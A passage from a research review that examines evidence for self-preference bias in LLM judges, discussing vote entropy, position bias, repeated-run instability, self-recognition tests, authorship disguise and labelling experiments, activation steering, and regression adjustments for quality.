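Across 924 such cases, swapping the order of the answers flipped the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time, almost always because it favoured whichever answer came first, and flipped the written verdict 47.5% of the time. Both verdicts were only about as accurate as chance, so the judges probably didn't know the answer. Forcing a verdict from the first token made their ignorance look like a firm preference for one position.

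Roytburg and colleagues read probabilities in a similar way, and they do not report how often their judges would have begun with a verdict. The problem may be small for some of these judges, since one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, began with a verdict on 99.8% of pairs in Villuri and colleagues' tests. A judge that chooses by position favours itself no more than one that chooses at random, so this flaw matters less for the question of whether judges favour themselves than for the claim that they are uncertain.

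On the tests with answer keys, a judge could also answer "T" for a tie, but binary entropy covers only two outcomes, and Roytburg and colleagues don't explain how they treated the probability of a tie. Suppose a judge gives a tie 98% probability and each answer 1%. If the calculation drops the tie and rescales the rest, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, although the judge was hardly undecided. If a tie counts as a vote against the judge's own answer, the entropy is 0.08 bits. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) avoids this problem by calculating entropy over all three outcomes, which gives a maximum of 1.58 bits.

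### Hard items against easy items

If judges guess when they cannot answer a question, their votes should be less decided on hard questions than on easy ones. Roytburg and colleagues report an "entropy gap" that was positive in 41 of 56 experiments and averaged 0.106 bits.

The paper introduces the gap as a comparison of easy and hard items, so it is presumably the entropy on hard items minus that on easy ones. But no equation defines it, and the chart's caption refers to the formula for the entropy of proxies' answers on hard items. The gap cannot be that entropy alone, because 15 of the gaps are negative and entropy never is. The average is also uncertain, because weighting each dataset's published result by its number of experiments gives 0.086 bits.

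If the likely reading is right, judges were usually a little less decided about questions they had got wrong. The gap was largest on TruthfulQA, at 0.252 bits, though only three judges took that test. It was 0.108 on MATH500, 0.086 on MMLU and close to zero on QuALITY and the news summaries. A gap of 0.1 bits is modest, about the difference between a vote of 0.80 and one of 0.74. The gap would be several times larger if judges guessed on most hard questions and were fairly sure on most easy ones.

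Close comparisons are another reason to expect a positive gap. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that both inconsistency between runs and disagreement with people depend on how close the two answers are in quality. A strong model may lose mainly close comparisons, as suggested earlier for GPT-4, and its votes on those would be less decided even if it understood the questions well.

The gap's correlation with the wrong self-vote rate was only 0.25, so the gap accounts for about 6% of the variation in that rate between experiments. With 56 experiments, a correlation of this size has a p-value of about 0.06 even if the experiments are independent, and these are not, because many share a judge. It is also unclear why guessing should produce a positive correlation. Guessing pulls the wrong self-vote rate towards 50%, so it raises the rate of a judge that would otherwise reject most of its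 bad answers and lowers the rate of one that would otherwise accept most of them.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to error even when models are answering questions themselves. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For Phi-4 it was 0.73 on biology but only 0.55 on mathematics and 0.50 on law. Qwen 72B did better, at 0.83 on biology and 0.73 on mathematics. All four models tested were overconfident where they were most certain.

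These results are consistent with the small gap between hard and easy items. Models give many of their wrong answers without showing uncertainty, and they may well show none when they judge those answers.

### Votes that are certain and wrong

When Roytburg and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-32B with Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-32B was confidently wrong on the MMLU questions that it got wrong and Llama-3.2-1B got right. It gave its own answers an average probability of 99.9%, and proxies' wrong answers 91.4%.

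The entropies for this pairing are not published, but the averages set a limit on them. Because the entropy curve bends downwards on both sides, the average entropy of a set of votes cannot exceed the entropy of the average vote. An average vote of 0.999 therefore means an average entropy of at most about 0.01 bits, so these votes were far from coin flips. For the proxies' answers the limit is 0.42 bits, but the true figure could be much lower, since an average of 91.4% could come from mostly certain votes for the proxies and a few certain votes against them.

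The control removes most of this self-preference too, leaving an excess of 8.5 points. But an unsure judge picking at random cannot be the explanation, because the judge's votes were certain, and nearly as certain when another model had written the wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues call what the control removes "evaluator uncertainty", but that term does not fit this case.

The cause may be a false belief about the facts. It may also be that Llama-3.2-1B explained its lucky guesses badly, as suggested earlier for Qwen2.5-72B's HSPP against the same opponent.

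The figures probably rest on few questions. Qwen2.5-32B had 66 hard items on MMLU across all seven opponents, or about nine per opponent if evenly spread, and likely fewer for a weak opponent. But the same pattern appears with other large judges and weak opponents. Against Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% and proxies' 87.4%, and the corresponding figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 95.7% and 89.0%. The judges may have been wrong on some of the same questions, so these results are not fully independent.

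Low entropy can also mean that a judge has detected its own mistakes. On MATH500 problems that Phi-3.5-mini solved and Llama-3.3-70B did not, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong solutions an average of 1.1% of its vote, so the entropy is at most 0.09 bits. Qwen2.5-32B was also almost certain on MMLU, but it nearly always voted for itself.

### Asking the same question again

Developers often cannot calculate vote entropy for current commercial judges because the token probabilities are unavailable. According to *VERDI* (2026), as of March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did not return them, nor did OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning was switched on. Developers can instead ask for the same verdict many times and count how often it changes.

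In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat each comparison ten times at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token and should in principle give the same answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. On items where its verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%. These figures imply that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight and was close to random on those. Flip rates across the judges ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%.

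The noise mostly cancelled out over a whole benchmark. When Gemini was the judge, the top-ranked groups of models were the same in all ten runs, but with the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Yagubyan found a similar division between stable and unstable items in a much smaller study of 29 pairs of good answers, with two OpenAI judges and 50 trials per pair. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About a third of the items never flipped, and a few came close to chance. The trials used a temperature of 1, which adds randomness, and presented the answers in random order, so some flips may reflect position.

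Both studies suggest that noise is concentrated in a minority of items, so an average entropy over all hard items would describe very few of them well. A better test of self-preference would group hard items by whether the judge's votes are consistent, then compare votes for its own answers with votes for proxies' answers in each group. If the judge's own answers got more votes among the inconsistent items, that would suggest a preference that acts when the judge has little other basis for choosing. If they got more votes among the consistent items, the cause could also be a false belief about the correct answer, unless the proxy gave the same wrong answer.

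A stable vote may still be wrong, or no better informed than a guess. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 US appeals court cases in which one of the judges had dissented, and asked three models which party should win. They put each question to each model 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Claude was the most stable, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The court's decision is an imperfect oracle label because the judges themselves disagreed, so a different answer from Claude wasn't necessarily wrong. But the results do show that a model can give the same answer 20 times without being much good at predicting the court's decision.

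The models were also unstable on largely different questions, so "hard questions" do not form a single category on which every judge guesses. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated.

### Judges that reason before they vote

When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final verdict token is almost useless as a measure of the judge's uncertainty. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), models checked claims against evidence and chose one of four verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998, because the model had already reached its conclusion in the text and the verdict token only repeated it.

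But when Xu sent the same prompts to the same model through two hosting services, the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. The services may have run the model in slightly different ways, so indecision may not explain all of the 22%. Even so, that figure is very hard to reconcile with an entropy of nearly zero.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found, more generally, that written reasoning concentrates the judge's probability on fewer verdicts, and that this can make the judge worse. Much of such a judge's uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it happens to write. To measure this uncertainty, an experimenter would need to sample several lines of reasoning for each pair and compare the verdicts. Unless Roytburg and colleagues sampled repeatedly in this way, their results with written reasoning cannot show whether the judges were undecided.

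### Ignorance and real disagreement

An undecided vote can also be the right response to a question on which people disagree. A judge that votes 50–50 on which of two good translations reads better may have correctly predicted that readers would split evenly, whereas the same vote on whether Venice or Halifax is further north reflects a lack of knowledge.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these two sources. Let p be the true distribution of experts' labels for an item, m the current best forecast of it, and y the next expert's label. Then

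H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among experts. The second is ignorance, measured as how much one more label would reveal about p. If the forecast is 50–50 because the experts are evenly split, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. If the experts are unanimous but the judge's forecast gives each answer an equal chance of being their choice, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit in both cases, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. To estimate the terms separately, Lail treats the judge's forecast as equivalent to a certain number of expert labels and updates it with the real labels already collected.

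Lail tested the method by having GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice, whose true biases were known, and predict how they would roll. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when the description was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

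On real human labels for pairs of sentences, choosing items for expert review by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, so knowledge of the judge may contribute little to the advantage on real data.

A vote near 0.5 could reflect real disagreement about which answer is better, or a judge that doesn't know. For self-preference, this distinction matters most on open-ended tests such as AlpacaEval, where either explanation is plausible. On tests with answer keys, there should be little real disagreement about the final answer, so an undecided vote is better evidence that the judge doesn't know.

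Ba and colleagues point out that a panel of judges has low entropy when its members confidently share a mistake. Their risk score, SCUR, therefore also considers whether a judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' votes would predict, and whether votes change when the answers swap places or the instructions change. With 17 judges on MMLU, the majority was wrong on 23.0% of items overall and on 6.2% of the half that SCUR rated safest. On Chatbot Arena, where the labels are human preferences, the corresponding figures were 34.3% and 19.5%. SCUR often improved only slightly on simpler measures. On MMLU, it ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 79.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best alternative.

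## Experiments that change what the judge can recognise

If a judge votes for its own answers because it recognises them as its own, its votes should change when an experimenter makes those answers easier or harder to recognise, or lies about who wrote them. Researchers have tested this by retraining the judge, disguising its text, adding labels and altering its internal state.

### Training a judge to recognise its own summaries

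Panickssery and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They showed each model one of its own summaries next to a summary by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary it preferred and, in a separate conversation, which one it had written. Each score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is chance.

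Without further training, only GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at recognising its own summaries, scoring 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. It also had the highest self-preference, at 0.71 and 0.91. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between recognition and self-preference, so the team changed the models' ability to recognise their summaries by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. As controls, they fine-tuned copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels.

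The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail.

| What GPT-3.5 had learned | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognising its own summaries (XSUM articles) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognising its own summaries (CNN/DailyMail articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Picking the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
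| Picking the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The recognition and preference scores rise and fall together, almost linearly. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, although they say the correlation alone cannot prove it. The control models fall on the same line, which the researchers take as a sign that fine-tuning introduced no other effect.

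But the controls also suggest a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may keep doing so when the question changes, especially as the prompts are nearly identical and all require the answer "1" or "2". If GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually the shorter ones, both of its scores would fall, as they did. Similarly, a model trained to answer "Which did you write?" may still be answering that question when asked which summary it prefers. The straight line would then show only that training made the model give the same answer to both questions.

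The closeness of the scores supports this explanation. After GPT-3.5 was trained on authorship, length, vowels or readability, its recognition and preference scores differed by 2 points on average across 16 pairs, excluding runs with only 2 or 10 examples. GPT-4's scores, without extra training, differed by more than 16 points on CNN/DailyMail. One test would be to ask the trained model an unrelated question, such as which summary names more people. If it still picked its own summary, the training would have taught it to answer the training question whatever it was asked, rather than improved its recognition.

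The results for Llama 2 are less consistent. After training on length, one copy scored 0.54 for recognition and 0.80 for preference. Another entry is probably a mistake. A copy trained to always answer "1" should score 0.5 when its votes are averaged over both orders, but its listed scores on CNN/DailyMail are 0.95 and 0.93. Including two scores that high would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

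Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was more likely to prefer its own summary in an XSUM pair when it was more confident that it had written it (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.41). Fine-tuning cannot explain that result, but something else could influence both answers, such as a tendency to claim whichever summary looks better. These experiments also had no oracle labels, so they could not show how much of the preference was undeserved. Roytburg and colleagues later reran the comparisons with proxies.

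### Do models recognise their own writing?

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) used "security questions", like those banks use to identify customers, to test whether models can recognise their own answers. Each of ten models wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the team removed answers that named a model or its maker. Each model was then asked to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five, and gave over 45,000 verdicts.

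No model recognised itself consistently. Choosing between two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's in 88% of cases, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's in only about 30%. If both models had recognised their own answers, both figures would be above 50%. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers, in roughly the order of public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as an exception. The pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked each model which answer it preferred. They conclude that the models were picking the answer they judged best, whoever wrote it.

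If a model answers "Which did you write?" by choosing the better text, its recognition and preference scores measure almost the same thing, which could explain the correlation between them in untrained GPT-3.5. Strong models would then seem to recognise themselves simply because their texts are better.

Models can sometimes recognise their own answers from obvious clues. Some models were over 90% accurate on a few security questions, often because their answers contained a characteristic opening, refusal or format. But no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% on any one question.

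Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. When the models had to name a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and chance was 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

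When Bai and colleagues asked the models whether they had written a particular text, average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, but comparing the models with that baseline may understate their ability to recognise their own writing. A model that claimed 30% of its own texts and 10% of everyone else's would have some of that ability, yet its accuracy would be only 84%. Some models may also be reluctant to claim a text. In one example, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". The naming test has a different weakness. Nine tenths of its texts came from other models, so it mostly measures whether a model can recognise the other models' writing.

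There is better evidence that models can tell their own writing from a person's. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the model could do this in four collections of texts. Its apparent ability to tell its own texts from other models' in three of the four mostly disappeared when the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, since its own had often been longer. When they showed it one text at a time, it distinguished its own writing from people's with 52.3% to 65.8% accuracy, depending on the collection. The base model, which had no chat training, stayed close to 50%.

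Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the chat model learned its own style during that training. It may instead have learned what chatbots in general sound like, which would help it tell its own writing from a human's but not from another chatbot's. Most studies of self-preference compare two chatbots, so this kind of recognition would do little to explain their results.

A model may also hold information about authorship that its answers do not reveal. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked three models of about 8 billion parameters whether they had written a given text, and the models' average accuracies were between 39% and 49%. They then built a classifier from each model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading. Correcting the models' answers with the classifiers' results raised accuracy to 83%, 66% and 88%.

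However, Zhou and colleagues built the classifier from texts whose authors they already knew. Its success shows that the activations reflect differences in style, but not that the model treats one style as its own. Another model's activations might separate the same texts just as well.

Judges' poor results on recognition tests count against recognition as the cause of self-preference. Familiarity could still be the cause, because it doesn't require a judge to know who wrote the text.

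### Disguising the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tried to hide the judge's authorship by changing a few words. The judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, with a short reason for each answer, then chose between their own answer and another model's in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict. On hard items, judges usually favoured the answers they said were theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

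Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The five main judges and four additional ones became more accurate on hard items. For each additional judge, the table gives the share of hard items on which it voted for its own wrong answer, calculated from its accuracy, and how accurately it identified its own answers.

| Judge | Wrong self-votes: original | Wrong self-votes: two words changed | Self-recognition: original | Self-recognition: two words changed |
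|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Both measures fell slightly for every judge, but most of the wrong self-votes remained. Mistral-Small-24B's results are hard to explain by recognition. Its wrong self-votes fell the most, although its recognition score hardly changed. It also voted for its own wrong answers 73% of the time while identifying its own answers only 8% of the time. Position bias could explain such a low recognition score if the researchers counted inconsistent answers as failures. Even so, explicit recognition does not seem necessary for a judge to vote for itself.

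The new words might have made the answers worse, so Mahbub and Feng tested this in two ways. They had each judge compare edited and unedited answers by other models, and its votes changed much less than when the edited answer was its own. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions. The 2,500 judgements showed no detectable difference in quality, and a sample of that size should reveal a preference of more than about 2 or 3 points.

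These checks make lower quality an unlikely explanation, but they do not separate recognition from familiarity. Substituting a synonym the judge would not have used makes its own text less familiar to it, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. The substitution would affect another judge less, because the original wording was not that judge's own.

Across easy and hard items together, the edit raised accuracy for six of the nine judges and lowered it for three, with changes ranging from +5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to −2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. Since DeepSeek-V3 improved on hard items, it must have lost accuracy on easy ones. The edit seems to have made it less likely to vote for its own answers, including the correct ones.

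Mahbub and Feng then disguised the answers more heavily by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both were in the judge's own style. Judges voted for their own wrong answers more often, and also identified their own answers more often. If style were the main cause of self-preference, the paraphrasing should have reduced it further.

The researchers conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. In the three-cities example, a judge that believes the answer is Halifax could rewrite the "Venice" paragraph in its own words and still vote for "Halifax". This result also casts doubt on the recognition question itself, because the judge had worded both answers and probably said that the one it believed was its own. The correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference on hard items could therefore also come from belief. A judge that had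 misunderstood the passage may also have weakened the argument for the correct answer while paraphrasing it.

In another test, the judge wrote a reason for the other model's correct option, and the other model wrote a reason for the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, while the weaker judges moved away from it. Mahbub and Feng think that the stronger judges recognised and preferred their own reasoning. But stronger models also tend to write better reasons, and a judge that simply followed the better argument would give the same results.

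The researchers also had another model rewrite Python programs in a different style without changing their output on the tests. On hard items against GPT-3.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 23% to 55% (consistent with 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22), while its self-recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Its accuracy also rose against Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, by 17 and 12.5 points, with no change in recognition. When the opponent was GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B's recognition of its own programs fell from 26% to 17%, but its judging accuracy did not change. The samples are small, but these results give little support to the idea that the new style improved judging by hiding who wrote the programs.

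### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with the name of its source, and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly preferred whichever summary had its name on it. On CNN/DailyMail the score barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.89. Swapping the labels lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.61 to 0.46 on XSUM and from 0.46 to 0.40 on CNN/DailyMail, and made no real difference to Llama 2's scores.

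A model's name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini against itself.

Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Their ten judges scored the sets of story elements described in the first section. For each judge, the team found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. One set in each pair was the judge's own, and the other came from another model. The judge then scored every set under its true label and under the false one.

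The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The effect was almost the same whether the label was true or false, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The table shows how much the labels changed the scores of five judges, compared with no label.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
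|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Some judges mainly rewarded sets labelled as theirs, and others mainly penalised sets labelled as another model's. Six of the ten did both.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, using 85 pairs that had received similar scores without labels. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

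This is strong evidence that a statement about authorship can bias a judge, because the text was identical under both labels. It comes closer to narcissism than the other results do, but the bias depends on whether the judge is told that the work is its own, not on whether it is. The study does not establish whether judges can detect their own work without being told. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, but the study used pairs that each judge had already scored alike, so a small difference was almost guaranteed.

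The unlabelled round described in the first section, where positive self-preference disappeared after the team's adjustments, is better evidence on that question. The sets of story elements carried some trace of the models that produced them, since a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the sets contained no prose by the judges, so a judge could have recognised its own only from the choice of elements, and the result may not apply to ordinary answers.

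Most of the experiments in earlier sections hid the author's name, so author labels cannot explain the self-preference in those experiments. Labels matter more when a model reviews a draft that the system has labelled as the model's own.

### Steering the judge from inside

Experimenters can also steer a judge, which means changing its activations directly while it runs. They find a direction, a pattern in the activations that differs between two kinds of text or behaviour, and then add or subtract it.

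Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations linked to its claims of authorship. They averaged the difference in activations between the two texts in each of 290 pairs, where the model had correctly said that it wrote one and a person wrote the other. At the best settings, adding this direction made the model claim that it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, whoever the real author was. Removing the direction reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%.

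They also applied the direction only to the text being read, not to the model's answer. This still changed which of two texts the model said it had written, so the effect wasn't just a push towards a particular reply. But the texts that matched the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical, so the direction may partly represent a friendly chatbot style. The experiment also measured claims of authorship, not preference.

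In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to change the preference itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models supplied the oracle labels. The team built one set of steering directions from the average difference between biased and unbiased votes. It found another set by optimisation, repeatedly adjusting each direction until it made the desired vote more likely. Ideally, steering would reverse the judge's incorrect votes for its own summaries and leave all correct votes unchanged.

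The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed. The last row is ordinary fine-tuning on the panel's verdicts.

| Method | Wrong self-votes | Correct self-votes | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged direction, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged direction, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised direction, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
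| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged directions reversed nearly all self-votes, right or wrong, but relatively few votes for GPT-3.5. They made the judge less likely to vote for itself without making it better at telling good summaries from bad ones, so in signal-detection terms they mainly moved the criterion and not the sensitivity. Fine-tuning reversed fewer wrong votes but did much less damage. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference reversed none of the wrong self-votes.

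When the summaries' authors were labelled, the judge answered "Mine" or "Other", so steering may only have made the word "Other" more likely. That cannot explain the results with hidden authors, because the judge answered "1" or "2" and the team had removed pairs where swapping the summaries' order changed the verdict. Steering must have affected how the judge compared the two summaries there, but it could have acted on style or apparent quality rather than authorship.

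It is also doubtful that most of the "wrong" self-votes were wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the panel's decisions, and the people agreed with 80.2% of them. But they agreed with only 43.8% of the decisions that classed a self-vote as wrong. In the other 56.2%, they apparently sided with the judge. By their standard, reversing 97% of these self-votes would create more mistakes than it fixed.

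A more direct test would combine the two steering experiments. The experimenter would apply Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction to a proxy's answer during a blind comparison and check whether the judge became more likely to vote for that answer. The experimenter would first have to remove the cheerful chatbot style from the direction, because a judge might like that style regardless of who it thought wrote the answer.

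## Statistical studies of many judges and many models

Retraining a judge or disguising its text can change more than what the judge recognises. In other studies, researchers leave the answers unchanged, collect verdicts from many judges on many models' answers, and adjust statistically for quality. The adjustment can fail if it counts poor grading as self-preference, and this risk is greatest on hard items.

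### Votes at equal perplexity

The perplexity of a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n)·Σ log p(t_k | question, earlier tokens)),

where t_k is the k-th token. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations, each with answers from two models and a person's verdict. For six judges, the researchers calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose answer A.

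Four of the six judges (two Vicuna models, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured answers that were more familiar to them, as measured by lower perplexity, more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, their votes were similar whoever had written the answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, such a judge might choose a much more familiar answer 70% of the time, whether it or another model wrote it, while people choose that answer 55% of the time. For all six judges, their own answers had lower perplexity on average than other models' answers, so a preference for familiar text could produce self-preference even if authorship had no effect.

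Random error cannot explain the first part of this result, because a judge that made more random mistakes than people would follow perplexity less closely than they do, not more. False belief is harder to rule out. A judge that believes Halifax is the northernmost city gives the word "Halifax" a high probability, which lowers the perplexity it assigns to any paragraph with that answer. Comparing answers at equal perplexity therefore removes some of the effect of belief along with the effect of wording.

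The test also left out GPT-4, the judge whose self-preference most needed explaining, because its perplexities were unavailable. Of the six judges tested, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b showed much self-preference. Oasst-pythia-12b is a counterexample. It overrated familiar text, and its own text was familiar to it, yet it slightly underrated its own answers. The researchers later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose ratings also followed perplexity more closely than human ratings did, but those models judged only other models' answers.

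Pombal and colleagues repeated the perplexity comparison with nine newer open-weight judges, using checklists instead of pairs. They divided the outputs into four groups by perplexity and looked for self-preference within each. Only the group with the lowest perplexity, the quarter most familiar to the judge, contained enough of the judges' own outputs for a useful comparison. In that group, judges wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' failures on LiveCodeBench, the programming test. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, the test of simple instructions. They conclude that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. But a quarter of all outputs is a wide group, and a judge's own texts may be the most familiar ones in it.

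### A regression with a term for the judge's own answers

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to adjust for quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six dimensions, including helpfulness and faithfulness to the source, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted

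R = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·Own + λ_F·Relative + η_d + ε.

R is judge j's rating of an answer on dimension d, and S is the average human rating. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "Relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family F wrote it. The coefficient δ_j measures the judge's general leniency, β_j measures how closely its ratings follow the human ones, and γ_j measures self-bias. The remaining terms are an overall constant (α), an adjustment for each dimension (η_d) and random error (ε). In the researchers' simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

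This model includes the slope that the model behind the DBG score lacks. A judge that rated answers at random would have a slope of zero and, on average, a self-bias of zero. A lenient judge would have a high δ_j, which applies equally to its own answers and everyone else's.

Self-bias was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for the two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, mainly because it rated its own answers harshly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare their size to a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size could change a ranking.

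Roytburg and colleagues object that this regression does not separate earned from unearned preference. The objection is partly right. The term β_j·S is there to account for earned preference, but it can only do so as well as the human ratings measure quality. A standard result on measurement error shows what happens when they measure it badly:

estimated γ_j ≈ γ_j + β_j·(1 − r)·Δ.

Here Δ is the true difference in average quality between the judge's own answers and the others, and r is the reliability of the human ratings, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. With β_j = 0.8, r = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, a judge with no self-bias would appear to have a self-bias of 0.02, about the size the study found. Such a judge would appear to favour itself if its answers were better than the others, and to underrate itself if they were worse.

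The annotators' ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's α of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But α can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all the ratings are high, and all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy human ratings can inflate their estimates. When they removed the two weakest models, self-bias fell slightly for every remaining judge, as it would if γ_j partly reflected differences in quality. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed positive self-bias even though it is not a strong model, and the results stayed similar when other models' average ratings replaced the human ones.

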